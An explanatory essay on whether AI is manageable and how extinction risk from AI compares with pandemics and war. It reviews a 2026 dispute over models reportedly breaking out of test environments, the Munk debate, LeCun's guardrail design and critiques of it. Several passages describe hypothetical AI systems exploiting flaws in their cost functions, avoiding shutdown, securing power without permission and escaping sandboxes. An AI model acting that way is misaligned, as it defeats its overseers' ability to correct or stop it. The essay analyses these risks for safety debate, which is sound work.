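# Is AI a manageable technology, and is AI catastrophe far-fetched compared with disease and violence?

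## What the two views claim and how global risks are compared

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Those who doubt this tend to make one of two arguments. The manageability argument is that AI is a technology like aircraft or medicines, which engineers and governments can shape until it serves human interests. The comparative argument is that disease and war have killed millions of people and AI has not, so an AI catastrophe seems far-fetched by comparison, and disease and war deserve more concern. The opposite view, called the AI-first ranking, is that AI is a greater existential danger than pandemics or war.

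### The dispute of September 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. He also wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger," in a line reprinted in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

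Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. (Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers and users intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This was his own estimate, not the company's, and *'AI could kill all humans'* (Financial Express) reported that he rates the risk from today's models as low. In a post quoted at length in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". Coxon was also more concerned about the future than the present. According to *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (Mint), he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor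 in his four months there. He feared that a tighter race would lead to corner-cutting.

*AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article by Broad and Metz from the same week, asked how people should weigh the fear of AI against older fears. Oren Etzioni, a University of Washington computer scientist and the first head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the bluntest reply. He imagined an AI that escapes a laboratory and kills millions, and a virus that does the same, and told the reporters that the comparison was not close: "The worry is the virus." James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, said the public might see it differently for a psychological reason. People tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why they think airliners are more dangerous than cars. Hammitt's point explains how people could fear AI more than the evidence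 warrants, but it doesn't show whether they do, because some new dangers are real and the same habit leaves people too relaxed about old ones.

### Two arguments, four positions

The manageability argument is about what people can build and govern, and it is compatible with AI posing a large danger. Nuclear reactors, for example, are manageable but not harmless.

The comparative argument is that, over a given period, an AI catastrophe is less likely than a catastrophe of the same size from disease or violence. This could be true because engineers prevent the AI catastrophe or because AI systems stay too weak to cause one. The probabilities could all still be alarmingly high. Concluding that an AI catastrophe is also less worrying requires a further premise, that worry should follow probability.

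Writers often present the two views together. The Korea Times' October editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argued both that extinction scenarios are far from an expert consensus and that known security practices can fix the flaws behind the summer's incidents. But people can and do hold either view without the other.

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, thinks both that AI is manageable and that AI catastrophe is far-fetched. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that biological warfare and possibly nuclear war are real existential risks, but that AI is "a made-up risk". He regards AI systems as products that can do damage and need testing and reasonable controls. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, accepts only the manageability argument. He told The Hub, a Canadian outlet, in 2023 that AI could wipe out humanity in several ways and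 that anyone who cannot control AI cannot control any other technology either, but he still hoped for a future with "advanced AI that we control". A September 2026 column in GZERO Media took the reverse position. Its author thought the end of civilisation implausible but saw little hope of regulation, because Washington and Beijing are each determined to win. President Trump had just rejected a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development and place outside evaluators in the companies. Hubinger accepts neither argument.

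| | Accepts the comparative argument | Does not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the manageability argument** | Jerry Kaplan | Max Tegmark |
| **Does not accept it** | The GZERO Media columnist | Evan Hubinger |

Some of these placements are looser than the table suggests. The columnist compared extinction with smaller AI crises, such as hacking, and not with pandemics or war as such. Hubinger is in the right-hand column because of the size of his estimate. He wrote that nobody at Anthropic has a plan for alignment yet, not that alignment is impossible. Much also depends on the word "can", since Tegmark thinks people can control AI but that they were going about it badly in 2023. Coxon, though alarmed, called himself optimistic about coordination between companies. Etzioni is hard to place for a similar reason. Etzioni (2026), *Etzioni on AI*, recounts a debate in which he and Tegmark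 disagreed over whether the OpenAI breakout was rogue AI or human error, but agreed that corporate self-regulation won't work. Someone may therefore accept the comparative argument and still want firm outside control of the industry, or believe AI is manageable and still think the industry is heading for disaster.

### The Munk debate

The distinction matters most when two people reach the same verdict for very different reasons. That happened in Toronto on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series that polls its audience before and after each event. The resolution was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, argued for it. Yann LeCun, also a deep learning pioneer and then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at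 the Santa Fe Institute.

LeCun expected machines to reach human-level intelligence and argued that people would make them safe. Before the debate, he told The Hub that safety was "just another engineering problem". He compared it to the turbojet, which nobody could have made safe in 1930 because nobody had yet built one. In his view, developers would begin with systems much less intelligent than people, run them where they could switch them off, and gradually make them smarter. If developers could not make human-level machines safe, they would not build them. LeCun already had a design in mind for keeping such machines under control.

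Mitchell did not think there was anything to control. She told the same interviewer that current systems had no desires or agency of their own. The commentary *Munk Debate on AI* quotes her dismissing "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI" on stage. The only scenario she found plausible was malicious people using AI tools, and she expected the resilience of societies and institutions to keep the harm well short of extinction. When the interviewer suggested that regulators had coped with gene editing, she agreed and predicted that they would do the same with AI.

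Mitchell and LeCun therefore both belong in the same corner of the table as Kaplan, but different evidence would weaken their cases. Rapid progress towards superhuman AI would weaken Mitchell's case but not LeCun's. LeCun's would suffer from repeated failures to control AI systems, which would hardly affect Mitchell's as long as the systems stayed weak. Kaplan has argued that something like human-level general AI may already exist, so he could not use Mitchell's argument. Bengio objected to LeCun's position on the grounds that anyone who proposes solutions to the safety problem has conceded that there is a problem to solve. LeCun could answer that a problem engineers will certainly solve poses no threat, but that answer depends on their being certain to solve it.

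Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the closing votes by email. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), first reported a result of 61% to 39%; the organisers later posted 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Nearly two thirds of the voters still sided with the losers, and because an unknown number of people answered the email, the swing may be noise. The vote also has no bearing on how AI compares with other global risks, because Tegmark told the hall that his side was only arguing that the risk was not zero, and a listener could agree with that while fearing pandemics far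 more.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The main forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In a population of about eight billion, that is more than 800 million deaths. Extinction is the death of all humans, though some surveys also count a fall in population to fewer than 5,000 people. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, such as lasting loss of control to AI. Rudyard Griffiths, who moderated the Munk debate, defined it similarly, as the end of human civilisation or a setback from which it can never regain its course. Global and existential catastrophes only partly overlap. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. A permanent AI dictatorship might be existential even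 if few people died at the start.

AI could cause such events through misuse, in which people deliberately use it to do harm, or through loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals people did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. Tegmark's example of misuse is a mass shooter with a superintelligent assistant that obeys every order. For loss of control, he points to species that humans drove extinct while pursuing something else, such as money from timber. He also describes a slower path, a borderline case under the definition, that would not require any machine to disobey. Companies, armies and governments hand their decisions to AI one after another, because those that refuse lose to those that do not, until humans no longer decide anything important.

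"Disease" covers natural infections, from everyday illness to new pandemics, and engineered pathogens, which people might release on purpose or by accident. Etzioni's escaped virus could be either. "Violence" covers crime, conventional war and nuclear war. Crime kills people steadily but in small numbers at a time, so the main risks to compare with AI near the threshold of a global catastrophe are pandemics and large wars. Some events fit more than one category, such as a biological weapon, which is both disease and war. Bengio told the journalist Stephen Witt, for *the ai prompt that could end world* (2025), that nothing came close to AI in the scale of its danger, and the scenario that troubled his sleep was an AI that engineers a lethal pathogen.

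### Why the ranking can change

Suppose, using invented figures, that hazard A has a 20% chance of killing ten million people this century and a 0.01% chance of killing everyone, while hazard B has a 2% chance of killing ten million and a 1% chance of killing everyone. Which hazard ranks higher depends on the outcome being compared, because A is much more likely to kill ten million people but B is a hundred times as likely to cause extinction.

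In the September dispute, Etzioni spoke of millions of deaths, while Hubinger spoke of everyone dying. Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800, far below the 10% threshold. The two men could both be right if a virus is more likely to kill millions and AI is more likely to cause extinction. They do disagree about AI itself, since Etzioni thinks rogue AI is "very far away", but his comparison with a virus does not address Hubinger's estimate.

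The claims also cover different periods. Coxon's warning was about the end of the decade, and Hubinger's was about the next ten years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, denied that extinction would come by 2030, which responds to Coxon but does not address most of Hubinger's ten years. Broad and Metz cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic over a hundred years. Comparing such figures usually means assuming a constant hazard, so that if *p* is the chance per decade, the chance over *n* decades is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ord's figure then becomes about one in 300 per decade, and a 10% chance per decade becomes 65% per century. The assumption is reasonable for natural disease, which is about as likely to strike in one decade as in another, but doubtful for AI. If the danger is concentrated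 in the years when machines overtake people, an estimate for a short period may miss it entirely, and extending the period beyond those years may add little.

Comparisons of global risks also depend on how risk is measured. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, set out a standard formula, *R* = *H* × *E* × *V*, which multiplies the probability of the hazard by the value of what it threatens (the exposure) and by how vulnerable that is to the hazard. A ranking by *H* alone can differ from a ranking by the whole product. In the invented example, hazard A is much more likely to kill on a large scale, but its expected toll is roughly 3 million deaths, compared with roughly 80 million for hazard B. Counting the lives of future generations would widen the gap. Benthall also objected that "AI" is too vague to serve as a hazard in the formula.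 The objection is fair, because a probability has to be the probability of an event, and AI is a technology.

### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the best-known attempt to put AI in the same class as older dangers, a one-sentence statement whose signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Bengio, his fellow deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Signing did not commit anyone to ranking AI first or to a particular probability of extinction. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed. He has since told Shapira, in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, that people would have to be "incredible idiots" to let AI wipe them out, and that he thinks this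 very unlikely. His positions are consistent, because even a small chance of losing everything can be a high priority when the loss would be so large.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. They doubted that extinction from AI was as pressing as the ongoing pandemic or the imminent threat of nuclear war created by Russia's aggression in Ukraine. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. Otherwise, the harms AI was already causing should come first. They also argued that the future of AI is "fundamentally within our collective control", perhaps more than that of pandemics or nuclear war.

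That last point restates the manageability argument as a comparison, and it does not obviously support their conclusion. People's effort may achieve most where they have most control, which is a reason to rank a danger higher. Their dilemma about the data centres also does not cover people who expect the danger to come later and the remedy to be slow. Bengio had told The Hub that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because governments had taken decades to do little about climate change.

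## The argument that advanced AI can be designed to stay under human control

Before the Munk debate, LeCun told The Hub that he had thought of a way to make human-level AI safe, but that nobody had built it and he did not know whether it worked. He ended the interview by saying, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." His solution is a design he calls objective-driven AI, and he set out its architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He left Meta in late 2025 and is now developing the design at his own company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer.

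### How objective-driven AI works

LeCun offers the design as a replacement for large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), a set of slides for a talk at MIT, argued that such models are uncontrollable because their errors compound. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be right only 37% of the time. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, which was too pessimistic. LeCun's own slides from April 2026, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), credit AI systems with proving theorems. LeCun also objects, independently of the formula, that a plain LLM has no separate step that predicts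 what an action will do and checks the result against a rule.

Objective-driven AI makes that check before every planned action:

1. A perception module turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world.
2. A planner, which LeCun calls the actor, proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the results. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss it as a causal model: given a state and an imagined action, it returns the next state.
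4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is lower for better states, and adds the numbers up.
5. The planner changes the sequence to reduce the total, and goes back to step 3 until it can find nothing cheaper.
6. The machine carries out the first action or two, observes what happened and plans again.

Control engineers have used this method, model predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns the world model and part of the cost function from experience. With the guardrails included, the planner has to solve a constrained minimisation:

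minimise Σₜ *C*(*ŝ*ₜ) over the actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, …

subject to *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*ŝ*ₜ, *a*ₜ) and *gᵢ*(*ŝ*ₜ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *i* and every step *t*

Here *C* is the cost, *f* is the world model, and each *g* is a guardrail, which a plan breaks if *g* rises above zero. The hat on *ŝ* marks a predicted state, so a plan passes if it is safe in the predicted future, even if it turns out to be unsafe in the real one.

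The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost contains basic drives that engineers hard-wire, and LeCun insists that learning must not alter it, because the machine's behaviour could then drift. The critic is trainable and predicts the future intrinsic cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the design, treats changes in the critic as the influence of culture, norms and other people. An abstract for one of LeCun's lectures, in TH Köln's *Interesting*, promises guardrails that "guarantee the system's controllability and safety".

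### A robot with a cup of tea

Suppose a household robot has to take hot tea to a parent in the living room, where a toddler is playing on the floor. Its objective is to minimize the number of seconds until the tea arrives. One guardrail keeps the robot at least a metre from the child, so *g* = 1 − *d*, where *d* is the predicted distance in metres. The planner finds three plans.

| Plan | Time | Closest predicted distance | Guardrail |
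|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the room | 20 seconds | 0.3 m | Broken |
| Behind the sofa | 35 seconds | 1.2 m | Met |
| Wait until the parent picks the child up, then have the parent collect the cup from a counter | 120 seconds | 3 m | Met |

The robot goes behind the sofa if guardrails are constraints, as in LeCun's 2026 slides, which describe a search "subject to safety guardrails". It might not do so under his 2022 design, which treated guardrails as terms in a weighted sum of costs. If the robot adds a penalty of 10 seconds for every metre it falls short, the direct route costs 20 + 7 = 27 and beats the 35-second route behind the sofa. A penalty of 100 per metre raises the direct route to 90, so the robot goes behind the sofa. But if somebody leaves a pushchair there and the detour takes 95 seconds, the robot takes the direct route again. A separate module, the configurator, sets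 the weights for each task. LeCun called the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal, and warned in 2022 that letting it adjust the intrinsic cost too freely could make the guardrails hard to control.

A strict constraint can still fail if the world model is wrong. Suppose the model predicts that the toddler will stay with her blocks, but she runs behind the sofa to see the robot. The plan satisfied the guardrail, but the child is now 20 centimetres from the tea. Replanning helps only if the robot can stop in time. In his MIT slides, LeCun suggests planning for the worst case, which would rule out the sofa route because the child might run there. But engineers must then decide which movements count as possible. If the list is too short, the robot is unsafe, but if it includes the child wriggling out of her parent's arms, the robot can never deliver the tea. They could instead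 allow a small probability of breaking the rule, say one in a thousand per trip. At ten trips a day, the robot would still break the rule three or four times a year, assuming its probabilities are right.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, finds that no approach is best in every respect. It describes promising results from FOSP, a robot-learning method that combines a world model with safety checks. But the safety claims hold only if the learned costs and the model are accurate and the benchmark's constraints match real physical hazards.

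Better predictions wouldn't prevent harms that the guardrail doesn't cover. The robot could keep its distance from the child but leave the tea on a low table, where she could pull it over herself. It could also shut her in a bedroom, which would satisfy the distance rule and speed up the delivery. Engineers can add a rule against each of these once they have thought of it or seen it happen.

The guarantee has another gap, because LeCun's design saves computation by letting a machine turn a well-practised plan into a reflex. When the machine acts by reflex, it uses neither the world model nor the cost module, so nothing checks the action against the guardrails. Safety then depends on how closely the reflex copies the plan that passed.

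### What engineers would have to write down

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects future AI to resemble LeCun's architecture in many ways. But he argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper mentions drives such as pleasure at the joy of nearby humans and discomfort at their pain, but doesn't explain how to program them.

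Byrnes tried to fill in the details. Human raters would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame on whether people were nearby, joyful, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network would learn to predict the scores, and engineers would freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. A robot could get near-perfect scores by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, since they would be happy, grateful, close by and free of pain. Byrnes doesn't predict this outcome, but he worries that a planner searching for low costs is also searching for errors in the cost function, and that the search gets better as the machine does. The frozen network would have to score scenes unlike any the raters saw, and the critic would have to estimate the cost of futures unlike any in its memory. There would be many such futures if the machine could invent new technology.

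Freezing the intrinsic cost prevents drift, but it also preserves any mistakes. The rule's meaning may still change, because the frozen module depends on a description of the world from a perception module that keeps learning.

Byrnes had to guess at the details because LeCun's paper gives so few, and he accepts that a solution may exist, since something in the human brain makes most people care about others. He has therefore shown that there is no good reason yet to expect LeCun's design to be safe, but he hasn't shown that it can't be made safe. LeCun has conceded part of this criticism. In his 2022 paper, he allows that the proposed architecture may have flaws that look unsolvable within it, and his 2023 slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

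### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He told The Hub that people seek dominance because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans, he said, are intelligent but have no desire to dominate, and the smartest people generally don't want to be leaders. He concludes that engineers can leave out the drive to dominate and build machines that are "subservient to us".

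This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically produces ambition. But most researchers who worry about loss of control rely on a different argument, instrumental convergence, which doesn't require any wish to dominate. Whatever goal a machine has, it will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, has more resources and prevents people from changing the goal. Byrnes quotes Russell's version of the point, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead", and applies the argument to hunger, pain and curiosity, three drives that LeCun had proposed for the intrinsic cost. If a robot's cost rises as its battery runs down, and its world model predicts that people might not recharge it, plans that secure a power supply without their permission will score well.

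The tea robot has the same problem. If its world model predicts that the parent is about to switch it off, a plan that keeps it out of the parent's reach scores better than one in which it is switched off before making the tea. LeCun could add a guardrail against evading the off switch, but he would then need others against persuading the parent not to use it and against getting another machine to finish the job. The dispute is therefore again about whether engineers can write a complete list of guardrails. Tegmark's point about species lost to the timber trade also applies to LeCun's orangutans, which people have driven close to extinction by clearing forests, without any wish to dominate them.

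LeCun's MIT slides compare writing objectives for powerful machines to lawmaking, which already directs "human and superhuman entities", by which he presumably means companies and governments. Lawmakers can manage with incomplete rules because courts interpret the gaps, legislatures close loopholes later, and the state is normally stronger than whoever exploited them. Overseers of a machine more capable than themselves would not have that advantage in strength. LeCun answers that the good side would have better AI, since well-intentioned people are more numerous and better funded than criminals. Byrnes replied that this works only if somebody has solved the alignment problem, because otherwise there are no powerful good AIs to do the policing.

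### Gradual progress and the jet engine

LeCun also expects there to be time to correct mistakes. In his MIT slides, he predicts that AI will become as capable as a cat, then a dog, on the way to human level, and that developers will solve the alignment problem by trial and error in sandboxes (closed test environments). He repeated his prediction of gradual progress in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said that AI advances step by step in many separate fields, so a machine with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity.

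Gradual progress gives engineers more chances to find faults, but only if weaker machines have the same faults as stronger ones. A robot that can't plan more than a minute ahead will never hide from the parent with the remote control, so years of safe use would reveal little about a successor that can plan further ahead. Trial and error also requires a sandbox that the machine can't escape, and LeCun himself blamed the OpenAI breakout of July 2026 on sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

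He uses the jet-engine analogy to argue that present ignorance is no reason to despair. He told The Hub that people now fly "in a complete peace of mind" because engineers spent enormous resources on making turbojets reliable. In Seoul he went further and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

The history supports one of his points, that engineers often learn to make a machine safe only by building it. But much of what they learned about jets came from crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in the air, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue by examining wreckage and testing a fuselage in a water tank. The accidents killed 56 people but left others able to find and correct the fault. Unlike a jet engine, a planner may also search for weaknesses in the guardrails meant to keep it safe. The comparison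 is therefore fair for AI systems whose worst failure is local and visible, which probably includes household robots. It offers little reassurance about a machine whose first serious failure could leave people unable to correct it.

LeCun's fallback argument is that developers will stop if they can't make AI safe. He told The Hub that there were precedents in nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions. Orion is an awkward example because its engineers wanted to continue. The project ended in 1965, after a 1963 treaty had banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space and the government had withdrawn its funding.

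### Regulatory capture and open models

According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, LeCun is more worried about regulatory capture than about human extinction. Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules in their own favour. LeCun fears that talk of extinction will help a few large AI companies get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or that outlaw open models, which anyone can download and modify.

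His reason goes beyond competition. He expects AI assistants to come between people and almost everything they read, watch or search for. In Observer's *Meta's Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025), he called this a bigger danger than AI behaving badly. In June 2026, he warned that culture and democracy are "in big trouble" if "a handful of companies" in Silicon Valley or China build all the assistants. He wants many open models for the same reason that people want more than one newspaper.

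In November 2026 he accused Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating the dangers to get open models outlawed and keep control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reported the accusation alongside Amodei's statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Fortune (2026) reported that in August Amodei had described the choice between regulation, with its risk of capture, and wide distribution of AI through open models as a false one.

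Companies do lobby for rules that suit them, and LeCun's concern would be reasonable even if AI posed no other danger. But it isn't evidence about the size of the danger, because a company can profit from a threat whether or not the threat is real. His concern also overlaps with the fear of catastrophe more than he suggests. If a few companies gained permanent control over what people can know and decide, that could itself be an existential catastrophe under the usual definition.

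Open models also create a problem for LeCun's own design. Its guardrails are immutable in that the machine can't change them by learning, but anyone who downloads the whole system can delete them. Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a company running a model itself can monitor users and withdraw access, but loses those powers once it releases the model. LeCun would again rely on better-equipped defenders. That may work against fraud or propaganda, but it is much riskier where one successful attack could kill millions.

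### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed the 2023 statement on extinction but also believes that controllable AI is possible. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that giving a machine any fixed objective is a mistake. LeCun's intrinsic cost is such an objective by design. Russell proposed instead that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do.

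A machine that is uncertain about what its owner wants has a reason to let the owner switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell proved this for a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot could clear a table that has a half-finished jigsaw on it. It thinks there is an 80% chance the owner will be pleased, worth +10, and a 20% chance the owner will be upset, worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot announces its plan and waits, an owner who knows what they want will allow the plan if it is welcome and switch the robot off if it isn't, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. In general, if *U* is the value of the action to the owner, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than max(E[*U*], 0), the value of deciding alone.

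The incentive disappears if the robot is certain about *U*, since it then learns nothing from the owner's decision. It also depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*q*, which drops below 4 once *q* is more than a third. A robot that believed its owner's judgement was that poor would go ahead without waiting. Ryan Carey describes a related weakness in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). If programmers make errors in the set of preferences the robot considers possible, it can become confident about the wrong preferences and lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. Russell's approach removes the need to list every guardrail in advance, but engineers still have to describe correctly how human behaviour reveals human preferences. That is also hard, because people are often inconsistent and their interests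 conflict.

### An AI that only answers questions

Bengio, LeCun's opponent at the Munk debate, would rather not give powerful machines goals at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it without acting to change it. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it.

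He also wants to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other machines. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm under each plausible theory and weight it by how well the data support that theory:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action)

In the tea robot example, suppose the Scientist AI assigns a 90% probability to the theory that the toddler will stay with her blocks, which implies a 0.1% chance of harm, and 10% to the theory that she will run to the robot, which implies a 30% chance of harm. The overall chance of harm is about 3.1%. With a limit of 1%, the Scientist AI blocks the plan, whereas a robot relying only on the most likely theory would have gone ahead. Weighing both theories addresses the problem of a world model that is overconfident in one prediction. It doesn't help if the right theory is missing from the list,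 and people still have to define harm.

A bigger difficulty is that a system that answers questions well is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which action would be most likely to make them rich, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short computer program could repeat this loop thousands of times a day. Many customers want AI that does things for them, so a company has a commercial reason to write that program. Keeping the Scientist AI non-agentic therefore depends partly on engineering and partly on its owners' choices.

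### From "can" to "will"

In Toronto, Bengio and LeCun disagreed over whether a problem that engineers will solve still counts as a threat. Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, thought the two sides had partly talked past each other, and compared the risk to fires in cities. An outside observer can reasonably say that fires rarely spread through a modern city, but the head of the fire department must take the possibility extremely seriously, because the department's work is what keeps fires small. LeCun takes the observer's view of AI risk, although he is one of the people working on the problem.

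Russell and Bengio accept that safe advanced AI may be possible but still rate the danger high, because a safe design would have to work in a system about as capable as its unsafe rivals. Companies would then have to choose it even if it cost more or arrived later, and the people who obtained it would have to leave its safeguards in place. Tegmark told The Hub that commercial pressure had already led companies to go against researchers' earlier warnings by connecting powerful systems to the internet and teaching them to write code.

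LeCun's own opinion of LLMs raises the same doubt. In 2023 he called them "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. By October 2026 companies were still building their agents on LLMs, and in Seoul he argued instead that developers can fine-tune LLMs to withhold dangerous answers and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. If LLMs become superhuman before machines built to a design like his, objective-driven AI will not protect anyone, and he will have to rely on fine-tuning or on the claim that the machines are still too weak. AMI Labs is not promising to get there first. LeCun said in June 2026 that "it's not going to happen next year."

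## The argument that institutions will manage AI like earlier technologies

LeCun's argument depends on a kind of machine that nobody has finished building. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, think people can keep control of AI with existing tools: safety engineering, regulation, and the caution of organisations that bear the consequences of their own mistakes. They made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the world a great deal. They explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that they chose the word to reject the idea that AI is an exception to the history of technology.

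### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms begin to use the products, and eventually they reorganise their work, and sometimes the law, around them. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these stages with large language models, an AI code editor, individuals who make simple apps with AI, and "extreme personalization".

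Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technical breakthrough does little to speed up a technology's spread through the economy. Their example is the electric dynamo, which barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, so they expect society to have decades to notice problems and respond.

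They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier research, they and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models are harder to test, as hospitals discovered with a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a medical software company. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the condition.

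Developers have shown the same caution with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradual testing because their errors could kill people.

### Intelligence and power

Slow adoption might offer little protection against a machine far more intelligent than people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People today have roughly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. They see AI as another such tool, so the contest that matters is between AI acting alone and people using AI, and they think people can stay ahead.

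Narayanan and Kapoor break the fear of losing control into two steps. More capable systems gain power, and powerful systems then act against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to see the first step as unavoidable and rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep growing indefinitely, but they would concentrate on the first step by limiting what AI systems have the access and authority to do.

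Narayanan and Kapoor's methods come from ordinary engineering. An AI agent that pays a hospital's bills, for example, would follow the principle of least privilege and get access only to what the job requires, perhaps the invoices and a list of approved suppliers. A separate program blocks any payment above a limit, and a circuit breaker freezes the account if spending suddenly jumps. Staff audit a sample of payments and can reverse them. Nobody has to approve every bill, because Narayanan and Kapoor think such a requirement would either lead the approver to sign off without checking or lose business to a less careful rival.

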